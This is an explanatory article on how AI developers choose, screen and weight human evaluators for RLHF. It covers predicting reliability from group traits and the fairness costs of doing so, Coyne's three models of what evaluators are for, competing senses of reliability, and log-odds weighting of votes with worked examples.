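# Predicting evaluator reliability from group traits, and what it costs in fairness

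## Scoring the people who judge AI systems

AI developers pay evaluators to label, rate or compare the outputs of AI systems, and use these judgments to train and check the systems. The literature also calls these people annotators, raters, labellers or crowd workers. Evaluators differ in care and knowledge, so a developer has reason to estimate each one's reliability, meaning how far the developer can trust that person's answers for a stated purpose. The developer can test each person directly or, more cheaply, predict reliability from a group trait, a feature the evaluator shares with others, such as age, nationality, political party or degree.

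Predicting evaluators' reliability from group traits may raise the average quality of the judgments that reach an AI system. It also leads developers to discount a person's judgments because others with the same trait performed poorly. Where groups differ in values rather than skill, it may record a minority's sincere view as a mistake.

### How judgments become training

The best-known way to shape AI behaviour using human judgment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict text from large collections of human writing. Coyne explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that a model at this stage tends to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including harmful ones. RLHF then uses evaluators to push the model towards better outputs.

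Coyne sets out the simplest version in four steps. Evaluators rank several outputs by some criterion, for example which is the least harmful. If more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, perhaps by majority rule. The developer then uses the combined rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores any output, including those no person has seen. Finally, the developer uses those scores to train the language model, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train on the preferences directly.

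Because the reward model generalises, a judgment about one output affects the scores of many others. Having several people judge the same item partly cancels out scattered mistakes, but not a bias that most evaluators share, and the reward model carries that bias over to new cases. The choice of evaluators therefore matters even when there are many of them.

Developers can also let a language model do the ranking, a technique called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. It costs much less than human ranking. In a variant called constitutional AI, people contribute their judgment by choosing written principles, which a model applies to outputs, instead of by making thousands of separate comparisons.

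### Excluding, assigning and weighting

Much of what developers know about scoring evaluators comes from crowdsourcing, in which many people do small tasks over the internet. Developers can use an estimate of an evaluator's reliability in three ways.

Some crowdsourcing platforms let customers exclude workers from a task. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, lets customers require a skill or a minimum reputation before a worker can see a task. Figure Eight sorted workers into three levels by past results and also let customers filter by country and language. Awwad (2018), in *Context-Aware Worker Selection For Efficient Quality Control In Crowdsourcing*, gives the example of a task about American football tactics, where a customer might admit only workers from countries that play the sport. The filter is plausible, but Awwad notes that it rests on the customer's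 own judgment and may be biased.

Task assignment keeps everyone in the pool and changes which tasks each person gets. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) gives the example of a worker whose estimated quality is 0.5 for judging the sentiment of a text and 0.8 for a classification task. A developer would send that worker the classification tasks.

After the evaluators answer, the developer multiplies each vote by a reliability weight, a number based on the evaluator's estimated accuracy. One evaluator with a weight of 3 outvotes two with a weight of 1 each.

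If an estimate of reliability turns out to be wrong, a developer who used it to weight answers can correct it and recount the votes, but one who used it to exclude people has no answers from them to recount. Exclusion saves the most money because the developer never pays for the weaker answers, and it can do so without necessarily reducing accuracy. In the doctoral thesis *Theoretical Analysis and Efficient Algorithms for Crowdsourcing*, Hongwei Li found that a small set of high-quality workers did as well as the much larger crowd that the budget allowed, and sometimes better.

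### Why developers predict instead of testing

The standard test uses gold items, whose right answers the developer already knows. The developer hides them among ordinary items and counts how many each evaluator gets right. These scores and the results on past work make up the evaluator's track record.

Gold items are expensive to produce because someone has to establish each right answer. Awwad reports that most jobs on Figure Eight carried between 50 and 100 of them. When no expert was available, customers commonly took the answer from a crowd of up to 500 people. A small set of gold items in a large batch also becomes less useful over time, because workers can collectively identify the items and take special care over them. Evaluators can also lose pay. Figure Eight's default was one test item per page of work, so a person could work for some time before failing and then receive no pay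 for that work.

A separate difficulty is that new evaluators have no track record, which the literature calls the cold-start problem. Even an experienced worker's record may be a poor predictor of performance on the task at hand, because an overall approval rate combines all past tasks, and a worker may have earned a high one by choosing easy jobs.

Predicting an evaluator's reliability can avoid both difficulties. Before the person has judged anything, a short questionnaire can collect demographics, such as age, gender, country and native language, and credentials, such as degrees, college majors, professions and certified skills. The developer can also record behavioural features of how each evaluator works, such as time per item, number of clicks, mouse movement and repeated answers. These accumulate only once work has begun, but they need no gold items. According to Awwad, they are good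 at exposing people who answer at random or impossibly fast, but much worse at ranking honest workers by skill.

Commercial interest in predicting crowd workers' performance from their profiles and past work goes back to at least 2011, when the patent *Predicting future performance of multiple workers on crowdsourcing tasks* was filed. It describes a system that gathers workers' social and professional profiles and applies learning algorithms to them, along with the workers' past speed and accuracy.

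Questionnaire data can be unreliable because some people answer carelessly or falsely. When Awwad collected worker profiles and had them checked for consistency, those completed in under 20 seconds were the most likely to contain contradictions. Even honest profiles may not predict accuracy well. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* reports no evidence of a direct link between demographics and performance in general, only effects in particular tasks.

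### The method of Li, Zhao and Fuxman

The clearest worked-out case of selecting evaluators by group comes from Hongwei Li, Bo Zhao and Ariel Fuxman. In *The wisdom of minority* (2014), they ask whether a computer can discover that workers with some attribute are better on average at a given task, and then send those workers the rest of the work. They had filed a patent application two months before the paper appeared. The patent, *Worker group identification* (Zhao, Fuxman and Li, 2020), describes the procedure in detail. The US patent office granted it in May 2020, and it belongs to Microsoft.

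The developer first sends a small part of a task to a broad group of workers and collects their characteristics from a questionnaire or from data the platform already holds. The patent's examples are educational background, college major, languages spoken, ethnic background, gender, age and hobbies. The patent calls the possible values of each characteristic "attributes"; for example, engineering, art and business are attributes of "college major".

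Next comes a search for attributes that go with accurate answers. In one version, which the patent calls bottom-up, the developer fits a linear regression across all workers:

accuracy of worker *i* = β₀ + β₁·xᵢ₁ + β₂·xᵢ₂ + … + βₜ·xᵢₜ + ε

Each *x* is an attribute of the worker, each β is the amount that attribute adds to or subtracts from expected accuracy, and ε is random noise. Suppose β₀ is 0.60 and a business degree adds 0.15. Every business graduate with no other relevant attribute then has a predicted accuracy of 0.75. A careless graduate and a brilliant one get the same prediction because the formula uses only their profiles. The developer ranks workers by predicted accuracy and keeps those above a threshold.

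The patent's main claim is based on the top-down version, which considers one characteristic at a time. The developer measures how strongly each characteristic is linked to accuracy, drops those without a statistically significant link, and starts with the strongest. The developer then ranks the attributes within that characteristic and forms a target group from the workers who have the top-ranked one. A further characteristic can narrow the group, for example to business graduates who speak a certain language. The developer ranks ethnic background and gender alongside college major, so either could come first if it predicts accuracy best.

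The developer can merge a small group with another one. For example, if only one worker in the test has a business degree, the developer can treat business and engineering as a single attribute. This avoids drawing a conclusion from one person, but the business graduate's standing then depends mostly on how the engineers did.

Finally, the developer sends the remaining work to the target group and trains a machine-learning model on that group's labels, so workers outside the group have no further influence on the model for that task. A patent describes what its owner may stop others from doing, so it is not evidence that Microsoft ever used the procedure on its own workers.

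Li, Zhao and Fuxman tested the method on real datasets and report that it significantly improved the accuracy of the final labels for the same budget, and in some cases for a smaller one. They present it as a complement to estimates of individual quality, with the advantage that it can identify promising workers before they have done the task. Li cautions in a thesis that for some tasks none of the attributes may matter, which would leave no group to target.

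Awwad's thesis gives fuller test results for what is very probably the same method, which Awwad credits to Li and Yu (Bin Yu supervised Li's thesis). Awwad compared it with his own method, which learns the link between profile and accuracy from old tasks and so needs no fresh testing. The main dataset held 926 multiple-choice questions and the answers of 400 workers. When each worker had answered ten test questions, the combined answers of the selected group levelled off at about 86 per cent accuracy once the group had 15 members or more. Selection helped most on hard jobs, where the results of random choice stayed poor and a longer test produced a better group, while on easy jobs a random choice of workers soon did equally well.

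Awwad had no independent answer key in that experiment and treated the majority answer of at least 280 workers as the truth, so a worker counted as accurate by agreeing with the majority. Awwad describes the method's accuracy measure as tuned to expectation maximisation, which guesses the right answers from the votes, scores each worker against those guesses, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. This produces a consensus-based estimate, a reliability score based on agreement with other evaluators rather than on known answers. The majority answer is often a fair stand-in for the truth on trivia questions, but when the question is what counts as offensive, the attributes that predict "accuracy" may simply be those of the majority.

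Nor is the budget advantage automatic, since the developer must pay for the test that reveals the good group. If *W* workers each answer *g* test questions out of a total of *T*, and *s* selected workers answer the rest, the developer buys

*W·g* + *s·(T − g)*

answers. Awwad worked through a case with 140 workers and 60 questions, at two-thirds of a cent per answer. Having everyone answer everything takes 8,400 answers and costs $56. Testing all 140 on ten questions and then paying a chosen six for the other fifty takes 1,700 answers, or about $11. If the developer already knew which six to choose, 360 answers would do, for $2.40. Most of the $11 thus goes on finding the group.

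On a fixed budget, the test can use up money needed for the work itself. In one of Awwad's comparisons, a developer who used twelve test questions could afford only eight selected workers afterwards, and accuracy fell to 71 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the rival method that skipped the test. Group prediction is therefore most useful when a developer can learn the pattern once and apply it to a long run of similar tasks, but an error about a group would also last longest in that case.

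### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose evaluators in 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and screened the candidates. The researchers labelled texts for sensitive content and ranked model outputs themselves, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them on each task. They also graded sample answers that candidates wrote from 1 to 7, and asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

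Coyne reports a soft cut-off at 75 per cent agreement with the researchers. The figure measures reliability only by the researchers' own standards, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged when they wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". A candidate who disagreed with them about what counts as sensitive was therefore rated a worse evaluator, whatever the merits of the disagreement. The question about cultural groups, by contrast, implies that candidates may know things the researchers do not, and Coyne criticises the combination as inconsistent.

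Anthropic took a different approach in the same year. Bai and colleagues banned a small number of evaluators who did very poor work, but did not otherwise filter them by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. They let people interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", and hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work as well as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. They still selected evaluators, mainly for the sophistication and variety of their written dialogues with the model. This is a prediction from a work sample, and it may well favour fluent, educated writers. The researchers also discussed hard cases with evaluators in a chat channel, where they could have passed on their own views.

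Screening labellers by agreement continued after InstructGPT. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of RLHF, gives two standard criteria for choosing them. One is agreement with each other, which tests consistency. The other is agreement with experts, which is used to keep only the labellers who score high on it. According to the review, agreement may remain low even after this screening.

Coyne's paper appeared in June 2026, but the company pipelines it classifies date from 2019 to 2022 and do not show whom those companies hire now. Coyne also finds that developers' reasons for their design choices are "often partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated".

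Coyne argues that a developer who wants evidence about a difficult factual matter should put people with the relevant expertise first, and may even leave others out. For example, a developer might hire physicians to check a chatbot's medical answers. Unlike age or nationality, a medical degree requires passing examinations. But it is still a group trait, and a developer who relies on it alone has not yet seen how a particular physician judges a chatbot's answers.

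## What it means for an evaluator to be reliable

When a physician checks a chatbot's medical answers, a developer might call the physician reliable for any of four reasons. The physician's verdicts may match the correct answers, match other physicians' verdicts, stay the same when the physician judges the same item a month later, or reflect what physicians in general think. An evaluator can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a developer has to know which one a reliability score measures.

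### Four senses of reliability

Accuracy is the share of items an evaluator answers correctly. Developers can measure it only on gold items, whose answers they already have. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that a developer who already knew every answer would not need evaluators. The answer key may also be open to dispute, since it often consists of experts' opinions.

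Agreement with other evaluators needs no answer key, and many teams rely on it as their main sign of quality. A raw percentage can mislead, because people also agree by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, discuss a set of utterances of which 95 per cent are statements and 5 per cent are requests for information. Two people who assigned the labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5 per cent of the set, so an observed agreement of 90 per cent is slightly worse than chance. The usual correction is

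*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ (kappa) of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that is interpreted in much the same way and works even when some answers are missing.

Self-consistency is the easiest kind of reliability to define. The developer measures it by showing an evaluator the same item twice, far enough apart that the evaluator does not answer from memory, and comparing the answers.

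Faithfulness to a population's views is how closely evaluators' answers match those the population would give. It is mainly a property of a pool of evaluators, because one person cannot reproduce a 60–40 split of opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, estimate that representing a population's views takes dozens of evaluators per item, if not hundreds, and most datasets have far fewer.

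Agreement does not guarantee accuracy. Artstein and Poesio compare evaluators to witnesses, who may "share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can raise agreement, while low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material. A pool that is perfectly faithful to the population can also be inaccurate, because it will reproduce the population's common mistakes.

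An evaluator's consistency over time guarantees even less. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) reports that one person, labelling the grammar of medieval Latin documents, chose the same part of speech 99.3 per cent of the time when the same phrases recurred weeks or months later. That figure doesn't measure whether a second Latinist would have made the same choices. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in ratings of AI outputs, where one evaluator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Even if each is perfectly consistent, their ratings will conflict because they are rating different things.

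*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2023) tested whether two of these measures together could show why evaluators disagree. The idea was that people who disagree with each other but repeat their own answers probably hold different, stable views, whereas if they also change their own answers, the item is probably ambiguous or the work careless. Sixteen crowd workers labeled 50 items from each of four language tasks, then labeled them again two weeks later. Two experts classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the classification did not explain the scores. The experiment was small, so the idea may still be right, but for now a developer cannot assume that evaluators who disagree hold different values if their answers are stable, or did poor work if their answers change.

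### Coyne's three models

Which sense matters depends on why the developer is asking people in the first place. Coyne distinguishes three possible reasons.

On the extension model, evaluators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. Evaluators should answer as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to defer to an answer they dislike.

Under the evidence model, evaluators know something that the designers do not, so designers would be irrational to ignore them. Their evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or a community's views, such as what its members find offensive. Evaluators need knowledge to give evidence about facts, but evidence about a community's views can come from a representative sample of its members or from a few people who are unusually good at predicting what the rest think.

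On the authority model, evaluators have some right to settle the question because of who they are, whether or not they are likely to be correct. Coyne likens them to a "mini-legislature". A lone crowd worker has no such right, but a group may acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the designers have agreed to accept its decisions. One objection is that evaluators cannot have independent authority over the designers, because the designers hire them and write the questions. Coyne replies that governments set up agencies that then operate independently of them, and that a developer could do the same.

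The table gives Coyne's recommendations for each role, with the sense of reliability that each implies.

| Role of evaluators | Relevant sense of reliability | Whom to select | How to check answers | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Accuracy against the designers' own answers | People likely to judge as the designers would | Designers' gold items; agreement between evaluators | Usually a single majority answer |
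| Evidence about facts | Accuracy against the facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between evaluators; gold items, if the answers come from an independent source | Usually a single majority answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | Faithfulness to that community | A representative sample, or good judges of the community's opinion | Comparison of the pool with the community; no designers' gold items or agreement scores | The share of evaluators giving each answer |
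| Authority | Faithfulness to the population, for the pool as a whole | A random or representative sample | Comparison of the pool with the population; no designers' gold items or agreement scores | A fair voting rule, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

Suppose 70 per cent of evaluators call an output offensive and 30 per cent do not. If their task was to reproduce the designers' opinion, the 30 per cent probably misjudged it, and the developer can record the output as offensive. But if the developer wanted to know what a community thinks, the 70–30 split is the finding, and recording only the majority answer discards part of it.

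The two ways of learning about a community also require different tests of reliability. When a developer asks evaluators, "Would most people here find this offensive?", a good survey could supply the right answer, so the developer can score each evaluator's accuracy. But when the question is "Do you find this offensive?", the only answer to check against is the evaluator's own view.

Röttger and colleagues make a similar distinction between descriptive labelling, which surveys people's beliefs, and prescriptive labelling, which asks everyone to apply one belief written into the guidelines. To test the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups that labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. People in the first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. They agreed 74 per cent of the time, but κ was only 0.20, which implies that chance alone would have produced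 about 67 per cent agreement. The second group received detailed guidelines, and its κ was 0.78. The third received only a short definition of hate speech, and its κ was 0.15.

The high score in the second group shows that evaluators can learn to apply a rule. It is not evidence that the rule defines hate speech correctly, and the low score in the first group does not make those people worse evaluators. The third group matters most for current practice, because its brief definition is typical of the instructions evaluators receive. Its members disagreed about as much as people asked for their personal feelings, which suggests that they fell back on their own views.

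### Combinations that defeat themselves

Coyne argues that some combinations of the models are incoherent, such as authority and extension. If a developer picks evaluators for agreeing with the designers, trains them on the designers' examples and overrules them when they disagree, the developer has removed the independence that would give their decisions any authority.

Extension and evidence also usually conflict, because evaluators cannot track both the designers' opinions and the facts unless the two agree. Coyne makes an exception for cases where the designers only want the evaluators to find the truth. The developer should then choose people who are good at finding it, even though the project began with the designers' wishes.

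A judgment can have authority and also be evidence of the truth. In an example Coyne borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because the jurors were randomly chosen and because juries tend to reach the truth.

Vague instructions can also cause incoherence. OpenAI's evaluators in 2022 had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A conscientious evaluator could have taken "harmless" to mean harmless according to company policy, community standards or their own judgment. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why evaluators in the RLHF literature so often disagree. If so, a developer who excludes evaluators who disagree will sometimes exclude people because they answered a different question from the one the designers intended.

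A company may also falsely claim that experts or the public made decisions that its own designers controlled, which makes the evaluators appear responsible for harmful outputs. Outsiders may find such a claim hard to detect. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read OpenAI's public documents on alignment from 2017 onwards, treating RLHF as both a survey and a form of content moderation. They conclude that companies disclose too little for anyone to judge how well deployed systems serve people with differing views.

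### A dose, a slur and a dying patient

Coyne's example of a factual question is whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a drug. Reliability here means accuracy, and the developer can take gold items from prescribing references. Consistency helps little, since an evaluator can consistently mistake micrograms for milligrams. A representative sample of the public is also unnecessary, because it would mostly show what the public believes about doses.

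Two good pharmacists may disagree without either being wrong if a question omits the patient's weight or kidney function, because they may make different assumptions about what is missing. Replacing them would not fix the problem, since the question would still be incomplete. Harvey and colleagues list five sources of problems in labelled data (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the evaluator's identity) and argue that each needs its own remedy.

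A reclaimed slur is an insult that some members of the targeted group have taken up for their own use. Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, so faithfulness is the relevant sense of reliability. The developer must then decide whose standards count, since the targeted group and the wider public may differ. Whether a slur is offensive also depends on the speaker. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), evaluators labelled 15.5 per cent of posts containing such slurs harmful when they assumed that the author belonged to the group, and 82.4 per cent when they assumed that the author did not. Two evaluators with the same standards could therefore give opposite labels if the developer does not say who is speaking.

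Recruiting members of the group does not guarantee reliable evaluations either. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to judge 100 posts for each of three slurs aimed at their own communities. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, did not exceed 0.33 on any question, where 0.80 counts as high. The researchers conclude that membership alone does not make someone's answer a gold standard. The study had only 21 completed sets of answers, from people who were recruited through AI research networks and given no training. Evaluators in the 2024 study agreed much more closely (κ = 0.76), so disagreement on this scale is not inevitable. Still, a developer who hires one or two members of a group cannot assume that their answers represent the group's.

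Assisted dying resembles the political controversies that Coyne assigns to the authority model, though he does not discuss it. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether it would be wrong for a terminally ill parent to choose an assisted death. The assistant could argue for one view, set out several or decline to take a position. Reasonable people persistently disagree about the underlying question, and a survey would measure that disagreement without resolving it. If 55 per cent of a representative pool want the assistant to set out several views and 45 per cent want it to decline, neither side has made a mistake that a gold item could expose.

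The company could also decide for itself, on the extension model. Coyne mentions several points in favour of this: the company's property rights, its interest in how its product speaks, and the advantage of having someone clearly responsible for the result. He nonetheless thinks it would be more responsible to seek binding input from the community on politically controversial questions, because the answers affect so many people. Binding input gives the community authority over the decision. A developer might put the same question to the same sample in a poll, but the results would then only be evidence, and the designers would remain free to do something else.

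### What a reliability weight has to measure

Because a reliability weight is based on estimated accuracy, it makes sense only if there is a correct answer that the evaluator could miss. On the extension model, the correct answer is the designers' opinion, and on the evidence model, it is the facts or the community's actual views. On the authority model, there is no correct answer until the evaluators have answered. A developer could still compute a consensus-based estimate, but it would only measure how often each person had voted with the majority. Weighting evaluators by that estimate would give people more say on the next question because they had sided with the majority on earlier ones.

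On the authority model, a reliability weight therefore seems to measure only whether the person read the item and answered sincerely. The argument doesn't apply to a representation weight, which scales votes so that the pool matches the population, because it isn't an estimate of anyone's competence.

A careful and honest evaluator may still have no settled view to report, so the conclusion needs to be broader. Ghafouri and colleagues found one evaluator who rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the assistant's greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. A developer could therefore also check whether evaluators understand a question as intended and give the same answer when it is reworded. These checks still compare evaluators'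 answers with their own views rather than an outside standard, so the main argument still holds. But they carry a risk for a body meant to represent the public, because someone torn over assisted dying may answer differently from week to week, and discounting such people gives more influence to those with firm convictions.

Coyne also requires an evaluator's ruling on what is harmful to reflect a reasonable view of harmfulness. This standard is broad, but an evaluator who marked outputs as harmful for bad spelling would fail it. Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, though, and if the designers do so case by case, they are again choosing evaluators who think as they do.

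Care is hard to measure from answers alone. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested common filters on two datasets in which the careless or dishonest workers were already known. The filters often removed people who merely disagreed. Most of the bad workers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of choosing at random. A developer who intends to weight evaluators only for care may therefore end up weighting them for conformity. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates competence separately from systematic disagreement between groups. In simulations, its estimates correlated at 0.81 with evaluators' true competence, though some items had too few minority evaluators to tell dissent from carelessness. Attention checks and records of time spent partly avoid the problem because they do not depend on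 which view a person expresses.

The jury example also weakens the argument. If a group's decision binds others partly because the group is likely to be right, its members' competence matters again, and a reliability weight has something to measure. Whether competence would justify giving members unequal votes is a separate moral question.

### Tasks that mix fact and value

Much of what evaluators judge is partly factual and partly not. An assistant's answer about assisted dying may misstate the law where the user lives or misdescribe the medical procedure, and it may also present the choice as more or less acceptable. If an evaluator prefers one answer because they falsely believe the practice is legal there, that is an ordinary mistake, and their role as a representative is no reason to train a model on it. A reliability weight could measure how prone an evaluator is to such mistakes.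 But if the evaluator has given only one overall ranking, a weight based on legal knowledge will also scale their moral opinion, so lawyers' views on the ethics of assisted dying will count for more than other people's.

Coyne answers that developers should split such tasks into dimensions and use the appropriate model for each. Lawyers could check the statement of the law, and clinicians could check the account of the procedure. A representative sample could decide whether the assistant should take a position, and the company could choose the tone. Coyne notes that even "helpfulness" breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. He cites some evidence that rating each aspect separately works better than giving an overall rating, but concedes that the approach requires more computation.

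Splitting the task leaves the developer to decide how much each dimension should count. Coyne responds that any system that produces a single score already makes that choice implicitly, and that the three models can be applied to it too, so designers, experts or representatives could set the balance. This is a fair response, but it shifts the disagreement to who should set the balance. One of Coyne's own examples is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. He assigns this question to the authority model while accepting that there is an objective fact about who won. A representative pool could therefore vote that the model should refuse to state a fact, and splitting the task does not settle whether accuracy or the vote should prevail.

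Dividing a judgment into narrower questions does not always make it simpler. Chance and colleagues asked evaluators separate questions about each post, including whom the slur was aimed at and in what context it appeared. Agreement was low even on the seemingly descriptive question of the slur's target, with alpha between 0.16 and 0.24. One post said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One evaluator saw a reference to Beyoncé and another saw nonsense, and they gave the context opposite labels. Evaluators needed cultural knowledge to answer the descriptive question, and that knowledge also varied within the group.

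Somebody must also sort the items into factual and evaluative ones. The two experts in the experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues, both postdoctoral researchers in language technology, did something similar when they classified items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. If trained people differ this much about what kind of question an item is, the choice of model for that item will often reflect the opinion of whoever does the sorting.

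Separating factual judgments from value judgments is hardest when a value determines what evaluators should count. A developer might ask clinicians to estimate how much harm would follow if an assistant gave detailed information about assisted dying. They would have to predict who would read the information and what those readers would do. But they cannot estimate the total harm without first deciding whether a patient's freely chosen death is a harm, and medical training is not a basis for deciding that.

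## How much weight each evaluator should get, and what a group average adds

When a question has a correct answer, such as whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a drug, a developer can calculate how much each evaluator's vote should count. The best weight depends only on how often that person is right. The developer doesn't know this figure for a new evaluator, and may instead use the average for a group the person belongs to.

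### The most accurate weights

Suppose several evaluators each vote yes or no on whether a dose is correct, and the developer knows that evaluator *i* is right with probability *pᵢ*. Assume also that yes and no are equally likely to be true before anyone votes, and that the evaluators make mistakes independently.

Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time is nine times as likely to vote yes when the answer is yes as when it is no. A yes from this person therefore multiplies the odds of yes by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a no divides them by 9. Because the evaluators err independently, the developer can multiply the factors from all the votes and choose yes if the result is above 1. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

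*wᵢ* = log( *pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*) )

and the developer picks the answer with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, showed that under these conditions no other way of combining the votes is right more often. The weights below use natural logarithms, but another base would rescale them all equally and change no decision.

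If three evaluators are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 79.2 per cent of the time. This is the sum of the chances that all three are right (32.4 per cent), that the best evaluator and exactly one other are right (43.2 per cent), and that only the two weaker ones are right (3.6 per cent). The log-odds weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker evaluators have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can never outvote the best one, and the weighted vote is right 90 per cent of the time. Overruling the best evaluator would take six evaluators with 60 per cent accuracy, all voting the other way.

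Weaker evaluators can still be useful. Shapley and Grofman consider a panel of five whose members are right 90, 90, 60, 60 and 60 per cent of the time. A simple majority vote is right 87.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than relying on one of the best members. The weighted vote is right 92.7 per cent of the time, because the two best members decide whenever they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

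An evaluator's influence depends on who else is on the panel, even though the evaluator's weight does not. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, the accuracies are 55, 60 and 70 per cent, and the third person's weight exceeds the other two combined, so that person decides every vote. If the first person improves to 65 per cent, any two members can outvote the third, and the weighted vote becomes an ordinary majority vote. Many different sets of weights therefore produce the same decisions, and an error in a weight matters only if it changes which groups can outvote the rest.

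On yes-or-no questions, an evaluator who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the developer counts their vote towards the opposite answer. With more than two options, a random guess is less likely to be right, so zero weight corresponds to a lower accuracy. Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, subtract the log-odds of a lucky guess, so an evaluator with 25 per cent accuracy on four-option questions gets a weight of zero.

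The developer can also convert the totals back into a probability. If the 90 per cent evaluator says yes and the two others say no, the odds of yes are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. If all three say yes, the probability is about 95 per cent. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) describes the optimal weighted vote as perfectly calibrated, meaning that answers with a stated probability of 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. The developer could use these probabilities to decide which items need more evaluators.

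Weighting evaluators helps more when their accuracy varies more. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain majority vote is optimal when everyone is equally accurate, and *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) derives an error bound in which the advantage of weighting grows with the variance of the judges' accuracies. In simulations in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), weights raised accuracy from 59.7 to 72.6 per cent in a panel of uneven quality but added little when all the judges were strong.

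### When the assumptions fail

When the starting odds are unequal, the developer adds their logarithm to the vote total and leaves each evaluator's weight the same. If nine in ten of a chatbot's doses are correct, the developer adds log 9, or 2.20, to the side of "correct" before counting any votes. A single objection from an evaluator who is right 90 per cent of the time then brings the odds back to even.

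The formula also assumes that an evaluator is equally accurate whichever answer is true. A hurried pharmacist might approve nearly every correct dose but also approve many wrong ones. An objection from that pharmacist is then stronger evidence than an approval, so the developer needs one weight for the pharmacist's approvals and another for the objections.

Nitzan and Paroush also assume that panel members have identical objectives and differ only in ability. This rules out Coyne's authority model, in which evaluators decide a question that has no correct answer until they vote. Shapley and Grofman suggest avoiding this problem by defining the correct answer as the one that a majority of an infinitely large population would choose. That definition suits a developer who wants to predict a community's opinion, but it would give a negative weight to an evaluator who sides with that majority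 less than half the time, however sincere and careful the dissent.

Shared errors harm a weighted vote the most. Suppose three evaluators learned from the same faulty textbook. Each is right 60 per cent of the time, and they always make the same mistakes. A fourth, who learned elsewhere, is right 75 per cent of the time. The three have a combined weight of 1.22 and the fourth has 1.10, so the weighted vote always follows the three and is right 60 per cent of the time. The developer would do better to use only the fourth evaluator's answers.

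Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss in a panel of nine language models from seven model families. On each of 1,000 items, the models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·*r*)

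independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine models worth about 2.2. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. The best single model scored 71.8 per cent. Neither weighting by accuracy nor a standard statistical method of combining votes closed more than 11 per cent of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

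People are less alike than these models were. On three datasets, Kohli's measure gave human annotators between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. Correlation is still a familiar problem with human panels, and *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives the same formula for how many independent experts a correlated panel is equivalent to.

Shapley and Grofman propose dividing the panel into blocs whose members tend to err together. The developer finds the best rule within each bloc, estimates how often the bloc as a whole is right, and gives the bloc one log-odds weight. The three readers of the faulty textbook would then share a single weight of 0.41, and the fourth evaluator would outvote them.

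Dependence can also help, if people tend to make different mistakes. In an extreme example from Shapley and Grofman, one of three people is certain to be wrong on each question, nobody knows which, and the other two are each right with some fixed probability. If that probability is 90 per cent, each person is right 60 per cent of the time overall. A majority of the three is right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for three independent people of the same accuracy. (When all three agree, they are always wrong.)

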